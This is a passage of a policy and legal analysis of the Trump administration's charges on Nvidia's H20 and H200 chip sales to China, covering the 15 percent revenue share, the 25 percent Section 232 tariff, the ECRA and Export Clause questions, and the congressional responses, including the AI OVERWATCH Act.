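There is little evidence that the money swayed the H20 decision. Trump reversed the ban in July, before anyone had reported a revenue share, and Nvidia later shipped chips without paying. The possible revenue, a few hundred million dollars a quarter, was also a small incentive for the federal government. Trump's approval of the H200 for a larger share looks more suspicious, but officials also cited Huawei's progress as a reason. Moolenaar's objection is more convincing as a warning about future licenses than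 as an explanation of the H20 decision.

The senators asked Trump who took part in the negotiations, which other companies might get similar terms, and who had judged that the deal complied with American law and international obligations, as Hansen reported for MeriTalk. They wanted answers by August 22. It is unclear whether the White House replied, but House Democrats were still requesting a briefing on the details on September 11, according to the letter from the Office of Representative Linda Sánchez (2025).

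### Whether a price can answer a danger

A 15 percent payment would not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, because the buyer would receive the same chip. If the chip posed no danger, BIS had no security reason to require a license, and without that requirement it would have no license to charge for.

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks had put a similar choice to Lutnick in a late July letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) published. They wrote that the administration was either now letting China buy dangerous chips or had restricted a major American company in April to gain leverage in tariff talks. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025), Bessent said the United States could negotiate over the H20 because it presented no security issue. That effectively ruled out the first possibility, but it left him with no good explanation for the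 April restrictions, since the chip had not changed.

The dilemma is not conclusive, because danger comes in degrees and a government may reasonably accept a small risk in return for something valuable. ECRA also allows controls that serve foreign policy, so a license requirement need not rest on security alone. A charge could be part of a sensible policy if it held sales to a level that officials considered safe, or paid for defenses against the harm. The 15 percent share did neither. Trump and Huang haggled over the rate, Bessent meant to spend the money on the national debt, and Sacks wanted Nvidia to sell more chips in China.

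### Credibility with China, allies and companies

Lutnick gave a more serious reason for the licenses when he said the administration had included the chips in a trade deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks themselves described critical minerals as a known vulnerability of the American defense industry, so the United States was arguably giving up one security advantage to protect another. But this reason doesn't justify the revenue share, because if China had already agreed to supply magnets in exchange for access to the H20, charging Nvidia 15 percent as well added no security.

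Krishnamoorthi and Meeks opposed the magnet deal as well. Kessler had testified in June that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and he denied having approved any to gain leverage in trade talks. A month later Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip." The two Democrats warned that foreign governments would conclude that the right corporate leader could get a control lifted, and that allies asked to impose their own controls would doubt American sincerity. When the revenue share became public, Krishnamoorthi called it "a dangerous misuse of export controls," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. lawmaker slams reported Nvidia, AMD China export arrangement*.

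Allies matter because Dutch and Japanese companies sell China much of the equipment it needs to make its own chips. Feith said in June 2026 that American negotiations with allies over this equipment had not yet produced results. If an allied government suspects that Washington will waive its own controls for revenue, it has less reason to ask its companies to give up sales. But Feith did not blame the revenue share, and those governments already had a commercial reason to resist.

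The evidence that China learned to press for concessions is somewhat better. Feith testified that the Commerce Department issued a rule in 2025 extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm, and that the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. China's control of rare earths may by itself explain that decision, but the H20 deal had already shown that the administration would bargain over chip controls.

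Companies learned that access to the president mattered. Warren and six other senators wrote in December 2025 that the Commerce Department appeared to reward the chief executives who were best at "wooing President Trump," according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025). The senators could not have known that after Huang lobbied the president and Nvidia received its H20 licenses, the company's lawyers declined to pay the revenue share Trump had announced.

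## What Congress did, and the change to a 25 percent import tariff

In November 2025, three months after Trump announced the 15 percent share, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill to stop it. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, was the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees BIS. ECRA already banned license fees, and the sponsors wanted to add a way to enforce the ban. Their BIS License Fee Prohibition Act would bar the government from collecting any fee charged in connection with an export license or committing the money to any expense, and would require it to return the money to the license holder, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025).

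Under the bill, the administration would have had to refund a chip company's money without being asked. This mattered because a company that fears for its licenses is unlikely to sue. But an administration that ignored the ban might also ignore the duty to refund, and the company would then have to sue anyway. The bill also covered only a "fee," so the administration could still try calling the charge something else.

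Congress had not enacted the bill by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still listed legislation on the role of revenue in export decisions as an option for Congress. The bill was also not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to put in the annual defense bill late that year.

### From a share of revenue to a tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China in return for 25 percent, but he did not make clear of what. He said the same approach would cover AMD, Intel and other companies. In a January 12 letter, members of Congress asked Lutnick how the administration would charge this fee when ECRA prohibited it (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They called the charge "likely illegal" and warned that it would encourage the government to approve more chips than was safe. They gave Lutnick until January 27 to reply, but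 Trump decided how to charge the fee two days after they wrote.

On January 14 President Trump issued Proclamation 11,002, which used Section 232 to impose a 25 percent ad valorem tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The next day BIS changed its licensing rule for chips of this kind. It had previously reviewed applications to send them to China with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers considered close to a ban. Under the new rule BIS would judge each application on its merits if tests by an independent laboratory in the United States confirmed that the chips did not exceed the permitted specifications. The rule did not mention the 25 percent.

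Under the proclamation and the rule, each chip goes through the United States before it reaches China. Nvidia ships an H200 there from a factory in Taiwan because BIS requires the test to take place in the United States, and the government collects the tariff when the chip enters the country. Once the chip has passed the test and Nvidia has its license, the company can send it to the buyer in China. Ron Wyden of Oregon and Richard Neal of Massachusetts, the top Democrats on the two congressional committees that write tax law, described much the same sequence in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published.

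Suppose an H200 enters the United States with a value of $20,000. Nvidia owes a $5,000 tariff at the border. Under the 15 percent revenue share, it would have owed $3,000 on a $20,000 sale, and only after selling the chip. To keep $20,000 after paying the tariff, Nvidia would have to charge the Chinese buyer $25,000. If it imported the same chip for an American data center, it would owe no tariff, because the proclamation exempts that use.

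The 25 percent rate came from bargaining that Huang described to lawmakers on December 1, 2026, in which Trump came down from 50 percent. "Of course, we would like it to be lower," Huang said, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift," Cameron reported. He valued the Chinese market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year, and said the company would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

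Huang was not an ideal witness, since he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). But he was specific about the percentages, he was under oath, and he had little to gain by inventing an opening demand of 50 percent. His account also matters legally, because a Section 232 tariff is supposed to respond to a threat from imports, whereas he described a price for access to a foreign market.

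### Whether Section 232 allows the tariff

The tariff corrected the most obvious defect of the 15 percent share, which was that no legal instrument established it. Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary investigates and finds that those imports threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging license fees on imports. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president impose tariffs. It contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

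*Learning Resources* therefore helps the administration defend the H200 tariff, because Trump can now point to a statute in which Congress delegated some of its tariff power. He could not do that for the 15 percent share. But the Court did not consider whether Section 232 covers a tariff like this one.

The Congressional Research Service saw good reasons to doubt that the tariff serves its stated purpose. According to the proclamation, the commerce secretary found that the United States made too few semiconductors to meet its own needs and depended on foreign sources. A tariff could reduce that dependence by making foreign chips more expensive for American buyers. Yet the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector, and lets the secretary exempt further uses. The Congressional Research Service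 could not tell whether any chips imported for domestic use would be subject to the tariff. The only chips clearly subject to it are those bound for China, and most of them would never enter the United States if BIS did not require it. On this view, the law allows tariffs only as a way to adjust imports, and the administration was instead "adjusting imports to impose tariffs."

Trump chose the 25 percent rate before he had the Commerce Department's findings. He announced it two weeks before December 22, 2025, the date Wyden and Neal gave for the secretary's report. The department had begun its investigation in April, so it did not open the investigation to justify the H200 deal. It had apparently still not published the report in March 2026.

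The administration's supporters can answer that some chips for domestic use might fall outside the exemptions, and that a company could avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States. The tariff would then discourage some imports and encourage American production. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on Section 232, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may have made judges less willing to do so.

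The point about production has some merit, but Nvidia could save money by making China's chips in the United States while still importing chips for American data centers from Taiwan duty-free. That would do little to reduce the dependence that the secretary identified.

### Whether the tariff avoids the two prohibitions

Even a tariff that Section 232 allows could violate ECRA's ban on fees "in connection with" a license application. Opponents can note that the administration issued the proclamation and the licensing rule one day apart, and that the White House had said in December it would collect the 25 percent fee as a tariff. Supporters can reply that the tariff and the license do not cover exactly the same chips. An importer might owe the tariff on a chip that never leaves the country, and a chip made in the United States could go to China under a license without any tariff.

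How much this mismatch matters depends on facts the government could produce. If nearly every chip subject to the tariff goes to China, and no American factory makes H200s for Chinese buyers, the mismatch has little practical effect. A court could also give effect to both laws by allowing the president to tax imported chips but not to make the tax a condition of a license.

Routing the chips through the United States both helps and hurts the administration under the Export Clause. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the government collects this one when the chips arrive. But the H200s then leave from American soil, so the administration can't argue that they were never American exports, as it could at least argue for H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China. The Congressional Research Service noted that if companies import the chips solely to export them, a court might regard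 the tariff as a tax on goods already being exported.

Two other defenses of the tariff look weak. The administration has not claimed that the tariff is a user fee, and a charge based on a percentage of the chips' value would make a poor one. The required test has a sensible purpose, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably check the same specifications. The Congressional Research Service cited media reporting that it was "widely accepted" that the government held the review in the United States to collect the 25 percent.

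The tariff is easier to defend than the 15 percent share, but mainly if a court accepts the government's description of it as a charge on imports. In Export Clause cases, the Supreme Court has usually disregarded such descriptions, as when it treated a stamp tax on a shipping document as a tax on the exported wheat. A challenger would probably do best to argue Section 232 and ECRA first, because a court could then strike down the tariff without deciding whether chips from Taiwan count as American exports.

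After Teter testified on December 2, 2026, that Nvidia had refused to pay the 15 percent, Gregory Meeks told the television channel MS NOW that with the tariff, "the president designed a way to get around the Constitution," according to Palmer (2026), in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*. The sequence of events fits his account, since Nvidia's lawyer objected that the 15 percent charge had no regulation or statute behind it, and the 25 percent tariff that followed had both.

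But that does not make the second charge unlawful. Governments often respond to a legal objection by finding a better legal basis, and they are entitled to if the new basis covers what they want to do. Meeks also described the mechanism loosely, as a regulation that made Nvidia pay for a license, when the administration had kept the payment out of the licensing rule. The administration does not appear to have answered his accusation publicly. Its official justification is still the proclamation's claim that semiconductor imports threaten national security.

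### The shareholders' lawsuit

The two Nvidia shareholders seeking company records sued in Delaware on the day Trump issued the proclamation. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements involving the White House and the Commerce Department (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*).

Stockholders often use such a suit to find out whether they have grounds to sue the company's directors. The court could decide the current suit without ruling on the tariff. No later ruling has been found. Nvidia, which owes the duty, would be a more natural plaintiff, but it has the same reason not to sue as it had over the 15 percent share.

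### What Congress learned about the licenses

ECRA requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information if the chair or ranking member of the appropriate committee asks for it. Democrats could therefore demand the H200 records without Republican support, which is an unusual power for a minority party. Warren and Meeks did so on December 22, 2025, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). They asked BIS for the information behind its decisions by January 12, and for a briefing before it approved any H200 license. Three days after the deadline, BIS issued the rule that made approvals possible.

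Congress returned to the subject in late 2026, in inquiries prompted by suspected Chinese intelligence links around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Wyden and Neal opened theirs on November 12 with a letter to Lutnick. They wrote that the administration had apparently tried to disguise an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff. They also questioned whether politics had influenced the approval of H200 sales, which came after Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million toward Trump's personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom.

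Wyden and Neal have so far asked Lutnick only to preserve records, including those on the Section 232 investigation, Nvidia's license applications and the department's communications with the company. The investigation records could matter most to the legal dispute. If officials wrote that they needed a way to collect the 25 percent, it would be hard to argue that the tariff was a response to dangerous imports.

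A week later Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license information under his own ECRA authority. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, Cameron reported. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the U.S. military has designated as Chinese military companies. After questioning Huang, Meeks said Congress still needed to know why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject" H200 applications, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

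These figures count approvals, not shipments. A license sets the maximum number of chips a company can send, but the buyer may order fewer or the Chinese government may discourage the purchase. If every approved H200 had entered the United States at the hypothetical value of $20,000, the tariff would have raised about $2.9 billion. The actual sum could be far smaller, because Nvidia owes nothing on chips it never ships. The company had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

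The approvals still show what officials were willing to let China buy, which is what the security objection concerns. BIS approved roughly a quarter of the chips requested, so it was not approving every sale that could earn the government money, though the total does not show why the rest lacked approval.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The measure with the best chance of becoming law regulates chip sales rather than the revenue share. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks after Trump approved H200 sales. It would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons, requiring the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries and giving members 30 days to review them. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

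Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it included in the Senate version in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing soon denounced the bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

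Support grew quickly after the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive became public. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that consensus was growing for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the final package. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill.

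The package had not become law by December 4, when Mast and Moolenaar were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

According to Faisal, the negotiated terms of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Two companion bills would require companies to track exported chips and would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

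The 30-day review may do little to restrain Trump on the H200. When Congress votes to block an arms sale, the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the chip review works the same way, a president who wants a sale will usually get it. None of these terms forbids charging for a license, so the administration could keep collecting 25 percent on any H200 sales that Congress does not block.
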